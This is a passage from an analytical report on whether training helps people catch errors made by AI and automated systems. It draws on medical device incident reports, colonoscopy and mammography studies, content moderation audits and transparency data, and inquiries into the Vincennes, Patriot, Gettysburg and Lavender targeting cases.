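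Training might have prevented some of the 18 use problems. In 11 of them, people made mistakes such as choosing the wrong settings or positioning a patient badly. In one case, an ultrasound user had replaced the manufacturer's settings with their own, and the scan failed to show a severely leaking heart valve. The patient later died, though nobody knows whether the delay in treatment contributed to the death.

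Six of the other seven involved an electrocardiogram device that people buy for themselves, so no hospital course would have reached its users. Five owners were having a heart attack when the device showed a normal rhythm. It can detect certain irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, and at least one owner put off going to hospital because of the result.

Few of the reports describe a clinician accepting a wrong output, the failure that human oversight is supposed to prevent. Such failures may be rare, but they are also the least likely to be reported.

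Later analyses use more reports but are less useful for separating device problems from use problems. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports to AI devices that the FDA had cleared. Most of the reports concerned two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. The largest source in the earlier set was a mammography machine, so the balance between device and use problems depends greatly on which devices researchers include. The FDA's main categories are malfunction, injury and death, and none is specific to a reviewer's mistake.

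Manufacturers also say little about user error before a device goes on sale. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found user error listed as a risk for only 30 of 691 devices.

Some evidence suggests that usage problems are not only a matter for training. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported usage problems (39 percent), compared with 31 of the 872 without them (3.6 percent). After adjustment for other characteristics, devices with usage problems had about three times the risk of recall, though the plausible range ran from no increase to more than tenfold. A recall normally corrects the product or its instructions, so manufacturers apparently did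 not blame every such problem on careless users. But Ren and colleagues counted devices rather than events, so some of the 12 may have been recalled for an unrelated fault.

### User error or design error

During the COVID-19 pandemic, someone working from home planned a patient's radiotherapy on a laptop with a small screen. They apparently clicked the wrong function and moved the target area. The plan later passed review with the mistake undetected, and the patient received the first treatment in the wrong place. The report mentions no lasting harm.

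This counts as a use problem because a person made the wrong click and a person approved the plan, but it could equally count as a design problem because the software let an accidental click move the target of a radiation beam. A better-trained reviewer might have compared the target with the original scan. A warning that the target had moved since the last version might also have worked, even for an untrained reviewer. Training and design could both have contributed to this failure, but an analyst who has to choose one category will record only one.

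The people who decide whether to blame the user or the device often have an interest in the answer. Manufacturers submitted 241 of the 266 reports, and some wrote that the device had worked as designed and that the user was at fault. A maker of radiotherapy software also wrote that its device had worked as designed, but said it would consider making the software easier to use.

A manufacturer can also give different explanations to different audiences. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents. It later told Reuters that the monitors had missed only one abnormal rhythm and that some of the incidents involved problems displaying data. Medtronic did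 not fully explain each incident, so the two explanations may refer to different incidents. They could also describe the same incident, since a poor display can confuse users.

Training cannot always make up for a misleading display. Surgeons use the TruDi Navigation System to see where their instruments are during sinus operations. According to Reuters, reports to the FDA describe at least 10 injuries since late 2021, most of them allegedly after the system showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. The company that owns the system says there is no credible evidence that it caused the injuries. If the allegations are true, training surgeons to doubt the display would have helped only if they had another way to check where the instrument was.

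### Errors missing from the reports

*AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* gives several reasons why hospital staff do not report incidents with devices. They may not realise that a device was involved or know how to report the incident, and colleagues may not expect them to report it. Errors that nobody notices also go unreported.

The FDA's database also does not record how often doctors use a device. Ten reported mistakes would be alarming for a device they had used a thousand times but reassuring for one they had used ten million times. *From model failure to system harm* concludes that such reports show that AI devices can be involved in harm but give no reliable estimate of how often. Babic and colleagues add that a manufacturer with many reports may just be more diligent about reporting.

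Reports often lack details about the people involved too. Of the 943 that Babic and colleagues examined, none gave the location of the event and 30 percent didn't give the reporter's occupation.

Asking whether the user had been trained would help, but it would not be enough. Investigators also need to know how many people were trained and did not fail, which they can't learn from an accident report. Suppose that 80 percent of the reviewers who missed an error had taken a training course, as had 95 percent of all reviewers. If everyone handled similar cases, the untrained reviewers missed errors almost five times as often as the trained ones, but the 80 percent figure alone would make the course look useless.

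### Skill before and after AI

Reviewers may also get worse at their job when AI helps them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. According to Sánchez, they compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent). The drop of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained after statistical adjustment.

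But the study was not randomized, and something else may have changed between the two periods. Patients in the second period may have been less likely to have adenomas, for instance if endoscopists tended to switch the AI on for those at higher risk. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss would last.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

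| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it, and neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were tested while they were still using AI in other examinations, whereas the Norwegians were tested when they no longer had it. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary.

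The Norwegian result does not rule out a lasting loss either. For the experienced group, the margin of error includes a drop from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The two studies also measured different things, since the Norwegian study did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres.

Learning with AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures when working independently. With so few people, differences in talent could easily explain the result.

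If the Polish drop in adenoma detection is real, endoscopists lost skill in the task itself, and lessons about AI would not obviously restore it. Regular sessions without AI might, but none of these studies tested them. The AI was off when the drop was measured, so the drop is not itself an oversight failure. It matters for oversight if endoscopists who find fewer adenomas alone also find fewer of the ones the AI misses, which is plausible but unproven.

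### A mammography programme that worked

The strongest record of successful review is Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, the AI marked suspicious areas and sorted mammograms by risk, so that most needed only one reader. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

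Sánchez summarises the trial's three analyses. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload was 44 percent lower. The more important measure was the number of cancers found between screenings, which include those that readers had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the lighter workload did not lead to many more missed cancers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused illness.

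The radiologists found more cancers without a higher rate of false alarms. Specificity, the proportion of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups.

Swedish readers may be no better at resisting bad advice than the radiologists Dratsch and colleagues tested, but a real system that is wrong much less often than that simulated AI gives its readers fewer chances to be misled. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers, who found a median of 71 percent of the cancers in a set of difficult cases when working alone. With an AI that missed those same cancers, they found 39 percent. Some women in Sweden may have had cancers missed in the same way, but the AI's help with other cancers outweighed this.

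The trial does not show how much the readers' training contributed. Trained radiologists read the mammograms in both groups, and the groups differed in the use of AI and the number of readers. The results also do not show how often radiologists corrected the AI, so a very accurate AI with mediocre reviewers might have produced the same totals as a weaker AI with excellent ones.

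## Evidence from content moderation

Content moderation offers much less evidence about training than medicine does. No published experiment seems to have compared how many of an AI system's errors trained and untrained professional moderators miss. Social media companies train thousands of moderators and check samples of their decisions every week, so they probably have the data to answer the question, but they don't publish it.

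### From a flag to a decision

A classifier scores each post for how likely it is to break a rule. When the score is very high, the software may remove the post automatically. *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation* (Feerst, 2022) gives the example of software that blocks an image whenever it is more than 95 percent confident. Human moderators handle the less certain cases, posts reported by users, and appeals against earlier decisions (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024, *Explainability and Hate Speech*).

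A company's choice of that threshold affects its moderators' error rate. If it lowers the threshold from 95 to 90 percent, the software takes over some of the clearer violations and the moderators review the harder posts that remain. Their error rate will probably rise, even though they are as skilled as before.

Ellen Silver, then Facebook's vice president of operations, wrote in *Hard Questions* (2018) that software sends each reported post to a team chosen by language or type of violation. The moderator sees only the post or, when context matters, the post with information such as the comments.

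For *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor that moderated Facebook posts in Phoenix. Moderators there had to decide whether a post broke the rules and, if so, which rule. One moderator spent less than 30 seconds on each post and reviewed up to 400 a day. The Snapchat moderators whom Calabrese and colleagues studied took an average of 18 seconds per post.

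### Eighty hours of training and a 95 percent target

Silver wrote that every new Facebook reviewer got at least 80 hours with a live instructor, then practiced on a replica of the real system. Reviewers then received a report on where they applied the rules accurately and where they needed more practice. They continued to get coaching, refresher sessions and policy updates on the job. Newton's interviewees described about four weeks of training, in which trainees judged posts in front of the class.

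The training Silver describes is at least four times as long as the Lahore physicians' AI course, but it covers Facebook's rules and how to apply them. Silver mentions no lessons on how classifiers fail.

Facebook used audits to check moderators' decisions. A second Cognizant employee reviewed 50 or 60 of the roughly 1,500 decisions a Phoenix moderator made each week, and Facebook staff reviewed some of those reviews. The target was 95 percent accuracy, and the site was at about 92 percent when Newton wrote. The target at Cognizant's Tampa site was 98 percent, which many moderators apparently could not meet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019).

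At 92 percent accuracy, a moderator gets about 120 of 1,500 decisions wrong. Reaching 95 percent would prevent 45 of those errors, or 38 percent. But the audits do not show whether that would take more training, clearer rules, or more time.

An individual's weekly score is also very noisy. With 55 audited decisions, a moderator whose true accuracy is exactly 95 percent will fall below the target by chance in about half of all weeks, and one whose true accuracy is 92 percent will meet it about one week in six. An improvement after a refresher course may therefore be due only to chance.

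The noise would mostly cancel out across a whole site. Phoenix had about 1,000 moderators, so auditors there checked at least 50,000 decisions a week. If Cognizant had given a new course to a random half of the moderators, even a one-percentage-point difference in accuracy would have been easy to detect. The auditors would have had to count wrongly removed posts separately from those wrongly left up. They would also have had to set aside cases in which the moderator rightly removed a post but chose the wrong rule, which Facebook also counted as errors.

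### Professional moderators with wrong explanations

The best experiment on how moderators handle an AI's errors is by Calabrese and colleagues. They asked 25 professional Snapchat moderators, none of them new hires, to judge 2,400 posts each. For a third of the posts, the moderators saw only the text. For another third they also saw the rule that the post supposedly broke, and for the rest they saw highlighted phrases with labels such as "target" or "dehumanizing comparison".

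The explanations imitated the output of an AI model and included deliberate errors. One post in ten was harmless but came with an explanation saying it broke the rules. Another one in ten broke the rules but came with a wrong explanation.

Highlighted phrases saved the moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4 percent of their time, while the general rule saved none. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, even on the harmless posts with false explanations. Each condition included about 2,000 judgements of harmless posts, so a large effect on accuracy would probably have shown up.

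This is encouraging, because wrong AI suggestions did a lot of damage in the experiments with radiologists and physicians. Calabrese and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which wrong explanations could persuade crowd workers, who are paid to do small online tasks, to change their minds about whether a post was hateful. The professionals may have resisted because of their training, their experience, or the instruction to judge the post and not the explanation. Everyone in the Snapchat experiment was a professional and nobody received training for the task, so the experiment can't separate these possibilities.

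The moderators may also have found the explanations easy to ignore. A moderator can understand a short post in a few seconds without help, whereas a radiologist who doubts an AI's mark has to interpret a difficult image. After the experiment, 80 percent of the moderators said they had looked at the general rule only when in doubt, and another 12 percent said they had ignored it.

### Members of the public as moderators

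Other experiments use members of the public instead of professionals. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) studied disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review site that lets users vote on such disputes. Fifty people judged 70 disputes each. Half of them also saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had written these suggestions using the votes and reasons of Dianping users.

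Li and colleagues added a short passage to one side's statement in many of the disputes and measured whether it changed people's judgements. When people had no advice, five kinds of addition moved them towards the merchant, the more powerful party. These were citing a platform rule, threatening the other side, offering or asking for compensation, using technical language, and padding the statement with irrelevant detail. Some of them helped the merchant even when they appeared in the customer's statement, because participants saw a customer's threat as mere emotion.

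The supposed AI advice weakened four of these biases, and the one caused by technical language was no longer statistically significant. But it strengthened the effect of citing a rule and created a new bias, in which people trusted a statement more if it contained a link, although the link led nowhere. One participant found the links more trustworthy "given the verification by AI", though the supposed AI had verified nothing. A short lesson might well correct that misunderstanding, but the experiment did not include one.

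Comparing the same dispute with and without an added passage is a good way to study bias when nobody knows the right answer. It works less well when the added passage is a merchant's offer of compensation, because the offer may make the merchant's behavior more reasonable, and siding with the merchant then isn't necessarily a bias. The suggestions also contained no deliberate errors, so the experiment does not show how often people would follow bad advice.

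In a third experiment, Mink, Wei and colleagues (*It's Trying Too Hard to Look Real*, 2024) asked 695 people to pick out AI-generated LinkedIn profiles. All the profiles were real, so participants were wrong whenever they marked one as artificial. When they saw only a photo and a name, their mistakes depended partly on the profile owner's race and gender. Showing the profile's text reduced this bias, so a change to the screen helped without any training. Mink and colleagues also recommend changes to training, but they did not test them.

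*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) examines people who report illegal content with the help of an AI that is sometimes wrong. Like most research in this field, it compares different designs of the AI assistant rather than different amounts of training.

### Teaching people to label hate speech

Researchers who build hate-speech classifiers need people to label thousands of posts, and they often train these annotators first. The work resembles moderation, though an annotator's mistake does not remove anyone's post.

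*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) warns that crowd workers without proper training tend to look for keywords, and may therefore label more posts as hate speech than experts do. In signal detection terms, untrained workers may have a lower threshold and lower sensitivity, since looking for keywords does not separate slurs from complaints about slurs. The experts in such comparisons include anti-racism activists and doctoral students in linguistics, who differ from crowd workers in much more than training.

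OpenAI made a similar comparison in 2023 when it tested whether GPT-4 could moderate content. According to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*, well-trained moderators did better than the model in every area tested, while lightly trained ones did about as well as it did. The model is long out of date, but the gap between the two groups of moderators is still interesting, though training may not explain all of it.

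*Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) cites a 2019 finding that annotators' racial bias can decrease when researchers make them aware of it. This is the closest thing to a test of training, but the annotators were reminded at the time of the task, and a moderator would need to remember the lesson for months.

Most projects train everyone and then measure how often the annotators agree. For *HateDay* (2024), 36 annotators practised on 100 posts each and followed detailed guidelines. The three annotators who labelled each tweet all agreed 93.4 percent of the time. This doesn't necessarily show that the training worked, because most tweets on an ordinary day aren't hateful, and people who label nearly everything harmless will nearly always agree.

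*Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), a project on posts from Myanmar, explains the problem with an example. Two annotators label 100 posts, of which one is hate speech. One annotator finds it, and the other labels everything harmless. They agree on 99 posts, but their score on Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is zero. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

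κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The second annotator always answers "harmless" and the first does so 99 percent of the time, so chance alone would produce 99 percent agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.99 − 0.99) / 0.01, or zero.

The Myanmar researchers feared that a single remote training session would not be enough, so they paired the annotators and had them discuss their disagreements after each round. They tracked agreement within each pair at each stage of training. Discussion can correct a mistake or spread it from one annotator to the other, and agreement rises in both cases.

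### What platforms tell the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation. The largest platforms must describe their moderators' qualifications and language skills, according to the European Commission. The official template, in a copy published by the trading platform eToro (2025), also has a free-text field for the training and assistance that moderators receive. A company can therefore describe its courses without giving the hours, the pass rate or the effect on errors.

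The numbers in platforms' transparency reports mostly concern automated tools. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025, the first period with a common format. Precision is the proportion of flagged items that break the rules, and recall is the proportion of rule-breaking items that the tool flags.

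| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Facebook's tools can be almost 100 percent accurate and still miss nearly half of all violations, because most posts are harmless. If 100 posts in a million break the rules and a tool misses 48 of them, it still classifies more than 99.99 percent of posts correctly. Moderators see a missed post only if someone reports it, so training them can't help with the rest.

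Some of the figures are hard to believe. YouTube's figures, taken literally, would mean that its tools catch about one or two of every 1,000 violations in user content, so YouTube probably calculated recall in an unusual way.

Snapchat's three figures cannot all describe the same set of posts. Out of 100 violations, a tool with 95 percent recall catches 95, and at 94 percent precision it also wrongly flags about 6 harmless posts. If these were the only posts, its accuracy would be 95 out of 106, or 90 percent, and any harmless posts it correctly left alone would raise that figure, but Snapchat reported 84 percent. It may have averaged figures from different countries, since it broke the data down by country, although the rules require a breakdown by language.

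Studying human review requires knowing which decisions people made, and the data on that are also unreliable. Platforms also have to send the Commission's public database a record of each moderation decision. Trujillo and colleagues found that X had marked nearly all of its decisions there as made without automation, yet reported making them on the day the content appeared, a combination the researchers consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated.

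These data cannot link training to errors because they do not show which moderator made a decision, what training that person had, or what the AI had recommended. A platform could fix this by publishing audit results separately for moderators who had and had not taken a given course.

### Decisions reversed on appeal

The DSA lets users appeal platforms' decisions to independent bodies, which provides an outside check on moderation. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, made more than 10,000 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In the 2,907 cases where its staff could review the content, they disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports a similar rate, 52 percent, for disputes resolved by such bodies.

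The 59 percent reversal rate covers only appealed decisions. It overstates how often platforms are wrong, because people appeal only when they think a decision was wrong, and most decisions are never appealed. Facebook alone reported about 172 million actions on its own initiative in half a year. The rate would rise to 88 percent if it counted another 7,378 cases as reversals. In those cases, the platform did not supply the content, so Appeals Centre Europe decided for the user by default, without finding a mistake.

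The pattern within one policy is more informative. The reviewers sided with users in 70 percent of complaints that a platform had left up hate speech, but in 45 percent of complaints that it had wrongly removed the user's own post as hate speech. Platforms may be too lenient about hate speech, which could reflect cautious moderators, a high threshold in the software or a deliberate company policy. Or the people who report hate speech may choose stronger cases than those whose own posts were removed. Neither explanation is very informative about training.

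### Mistakes with other causes

According to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?*, Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's early content rules, said outsourced moderators are ineffective because they are typically poorly paid, inadequately trained and traumatized. All three causes may well matter, but low pay and trauma need different remedies from inadequate training.

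Unclear rules cause some mistakes that even excellent training could not prevent. After the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, managers told the Phoenix moderators to remove a video and a few hours later told them to leave it up. The instructions appeared out of order in an internal news feed, and six current and former employees told Newton that they had made mistakes because an outdated instruction was at the top. Even perfect training would probably not have prevented those mistakes. When Facebook's rules did not cover images of choking, a team leader made up a rule, and moderators who followed it had little way of knowing whether Facebook agreed.

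Moderators' language skills depend more on hiring than on training, since nobody can learn a language in 80 hours of training. Silver wrote that Facebook wanted Spanish speakers from Mexico, not Spain, to review Mexican posts, because it often takes a local to understand a word's meaning. The Snapchat moderators said they were usually unsure because of slang, unknown words or missing cultural context. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* estimates that languages in X's moderation "blind spots" account for an average of 31 percent of tweets in the countries where they are official.

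The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Silver denied that Facebook had quotas and said it encouraged reviewers to take the time they needed. Newton also found no formal quota in Phoenix, but managers there asked a moderator to explain himself when his daily total fell into the 200s. He could ask a more knowledgeable colleague for help, but that took time. Training a moderator to recognize a doubtful case is of limited use if asking for help counts against him.

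Distress can also affect judgement. Newton describes a trainee who had a panic attack after judging a video of a murder in front of her class, and former moderators who had symptoms of trauma long after they left. Some moderators came to believe the conspiracy theories they were reviewing. Several quit after about a year, taking their experience with them. Facebook said these accounts did not reflect most moderators' daily experience. But if the accounts are even partly right, longer training with violent videos could make some people worse at the job.

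### When people disagree about the right answer

Whether a joke is hate speech may have no correct answer, unlike whether a patient has a brain haemorrhage, which a later scan can often settle. Feerst warns against mistaking disagreement about hate speech for inaccuracy, since sensible people define it differently and would still disagree however well they were trained.

The way researchers ask the question can also matter. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) compared five layouts of a labelling task using the same tweets. For example, one layout showed all the options on one screen, while another asked separate questions about hate speech and offensive language. The layout affected the performance of models trained on the labels.

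Even professional moderators' scores are hard to interpret. The least accurate Snapchat moderator scored 73 percent when judging posts without explanations. Nine in ten of the posts broke the rules, so marking every post as a violation would have scored 90 percent. The moderator may have been too lenient, but Calabrese and colleagues point out that the answer key came from crowd workers, whereas platforms treat professional moderators' own decisions as correct. The key may have been wrong in some of the cases where the moderator disagreed with it.

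Disagreement also sets a minimum for the measured error rate. If equally competent auditors disagree about 8 posts in 100, a moderator who is as good as the auditors will appear to make errors on about 8 percent of posts. Suppose the apparent error rate is 12 percent for untrained moderators and 10 percent for trained ones. The training share is then 2/12, or 17 percent. But if 8 of the 12 apparent errors are disagreements that training could not resolve, training has prevented two of the four real errors, or half.

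Agreement between moderators and auditors can also hide errors. One Phoenix moderator told Newton that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, Cognizant would count the decision as correct. If the trainers also carry out the audits, moderators may learn the trainers' mistakes along with their rules, and the accuracy score will still go up.

This is less of a problem for a company's own rules than for the law. Facebook decides what its rules mean, so a moderator who learns to agree with Facebook has learned to apply them correctly. But a company can be wrong about whether a post is illegal, and as Feerst notes, most such decisions never reach a court, so nobody finds out what the right answer was.

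## Inquiries into errors with military targeting aids

Armed forces rarely publish figures on how well their people check targeting systems. Most of what outsiders know comes from a few disasters and near misses in which investigators or journalists later worked out what the system displayed and how people responded. The older cases involve conventional automation, but the crews, like reviewers of AI, had to decide quickly whether the machine's information about a target was right.

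### The crew that misread correct data

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, an air-defence system that tracks aircraft by radar, helps the crew identify them and guides missiles against them. The crew believed they were firing at an Iranian fighter.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the Aegis system as having worked correctly. It identified a climbing civilian aircraft, while the crew reported a descending military one. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, also found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing. Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may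 have played a major role.

The crew had about seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and the launch of their missiles, all while the ship was fighting Iranian boats. Intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. A crew in that position will set a low threshold for calling an aircraft hostile. That is understandable when missing a real attacker could sink the ship, but it endangers any airliner nearby.

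The crew apparently failed to take in the correct data, rather than considering it and rejecting it. The Berlin students similarly opened the right display and then remembered a normal flow of nitrogen. Acting against correct data looks like under-reliance, but telling people to trust the system more would not help someone who already thinks it shows a descending fighter.

The ship's displays made this mistake easier to make. The large screens did not show altitude, so a crew member had to read it from a small display and compare it with earlier readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended improving the displays.

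More practice with the equipment might have prevented one part of the error, a crew member's report that the aircraft was transmitting a military identification code. According to Fogarty's inquiry, the signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport, because the operator had left the equipment querying that spot after the airliner had moved away. Nobody knows whether the captain would have held fire without that report, since he would still have been told that the aircraft was descending.

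The Navy had not taught its crews to trust Aegis blindly. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote a 1991 training manual that warned the identification equipment might be faulty. Under the manual, crews were to assume an aircraft was an enemy if it had not given the correct reply and time was short. Such a lesson mostly lowers the threshold for treating an aircraft as hostile, which endangers airliners.

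After the shootdown, the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which developed team training and new displays. Researchers tested some of the training in simulators, and trained teams generally did better. That is more evidence than most accidents produce, but it does not show whether crews at sea now make fewer such mistakes. Warships shoot at airliners so rarely that even a very effective course would not noticeably change the accident record.

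### The crews that believed a wrong classification

The Army's Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles from the ground, failed in the opposite way during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The software classified a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 as enemy missiles, and the batteries shot them down, killing the Tornado's two crew members and the F/A-18's pilot. In some of the incidents, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode that required a person to confirm the target before it fired, and confirming it was a commission error.

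The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, which reported in 2004, found many contributing causes. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed, so it did not answer the battery's query. Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, covered types from all over the world instead of only those Iraq might have. The battery's full set of communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture that other units had. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they thought the aircraft was a missile coming at them.

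The board also listed training. It found that the crew were fully trained, but that their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than on the threats they would face in Iraq or on identifying false alarms. Inquiry findings on training are rarely more specific than this, and error-exposure training would be an obvious remedy. The board also thought that Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited a little longer. A crew that had seen false alarms disappear during training might have known to wait, if they were willing to risk their lives in case the threat was real.

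Better training alone might have saved the Tornado, but so might working identification equipment or narrower criteria. The board could therefore be right to blame training even if training mattered no more than the other causes.

The US Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It said a series of human and machine failures had combined to cause the accidents. The board also said Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software were poorly suited to the war in Iraq, and noted that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

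The problem with the crews' training was its content. They had learned what the Army taught them, and more hours of the same course would have made them trust the software even more. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because a crew facing a ballistic missile has very little time to decide. Trusting the software saves lives under missile attack, but it was a bad habit over Iraq in 2003, where most of the objects in the sky were friendly aircraft.

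John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who spent decades working on Patriot for the Army, criticised its training for relying on rote drills instead of practice in judgement. He argued that a semi-automatic system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one. The crew can press the button that stops a launch, but they have no basis for deciding when to press it. Hawley's argument strongly supports training, though it concerns skill in air defence more than knowledge about automation. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita add that Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it.

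The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which it said would require changes to the software, displays and training. Hawley was still criticising Patriot training in 2017. There seems to be no public test that gave crews with the old and the new training the same deliberately inserted false classifications, so the effect of any changes in training is unknown. Even a fall in accidents would not show whether training was responsible, because the Army would have changed the software and displays at the same time.

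### Similar automation in two services

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare Patriot with Aegis because the two systems automate much the same tasks, but the Army and the Navy trained and organised their crews very differently.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Firing without human action | Possible, and a person can stop it | Possible, and a person can stop it |
| Usual way of working | Automatic mode by default | Several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft |
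| What training stressed | Drills and quick reactions | Possible equipment faults and the crew's responsibility |
| Best-known error | Crews accepted wrong classifications | A crew misread correct data |

The comparison suggests that training and procedure influence which kind of error a crew makes. It is less useful for deciding which service makes fewer errors, because the table lists only two shootdowns for one system and one for the other, and nobody has published how many friendly or civilian aircraft each system tracked without incident.

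The comparison also cannot separate the effect of training from the other differences between the services. An Aegis cruiser has several people to identify an aircraft, and they work under different rules from a Patriot crew. As with the West Point cadets and the civilians, the two groups differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in their results to training. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat training as one of several organisational choices, along with doctrine, staffing and certification.

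A more recent accident makes the Navy's approach look less protective. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. It hit the first and missed the second, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The missile passed within one or two plane lengths of the second jet.

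The circumstances resembled those of 1988. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing missiles at American ships for months, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for more missiles. A legal officer elsewhere in the strike group noticed that one supposed missile had a blue track, the marking for a friendly aircraft. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the battle watch captain then gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes. The lawyer presumably had less air defence training than the people firing, and may have noticed the error because they were not the one under attack.

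### Lavender and the error rate that commanders accepted

Reviewers may also let errors through because their commanders have decided to tolerate them. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 published Yuval Abraham's account of Lavender, an AI system that Israel used in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that it marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants early in the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

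One person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. Checking the target's sex can catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who shares a militant's name or inherited a militant's old phone.

The same officers said the army approved Lavender for wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding the system right about 90 percent of the time. If that figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were listed by mistake. On this account, commanders had accepted the error rate before any reviewer saw a name, and the short check was part of the policy. Training the reviewers would have made little difference, because even an expert can't investigate someone in 20 seconds.

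The Israeli army disputed this account. It denied using an AI system to identify terrorists, described its information systems as tools for analysts, and said analysts had to examine independently whether each target was lawful. If those were the rules in practice, officers who spent 20 seconds on a name were breaking them, and poor training or supervision could explain why. The two accounts imply different remedies, but establishing which is accurate would require orders, logs and review times that the army has not released.

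### The school in Minab

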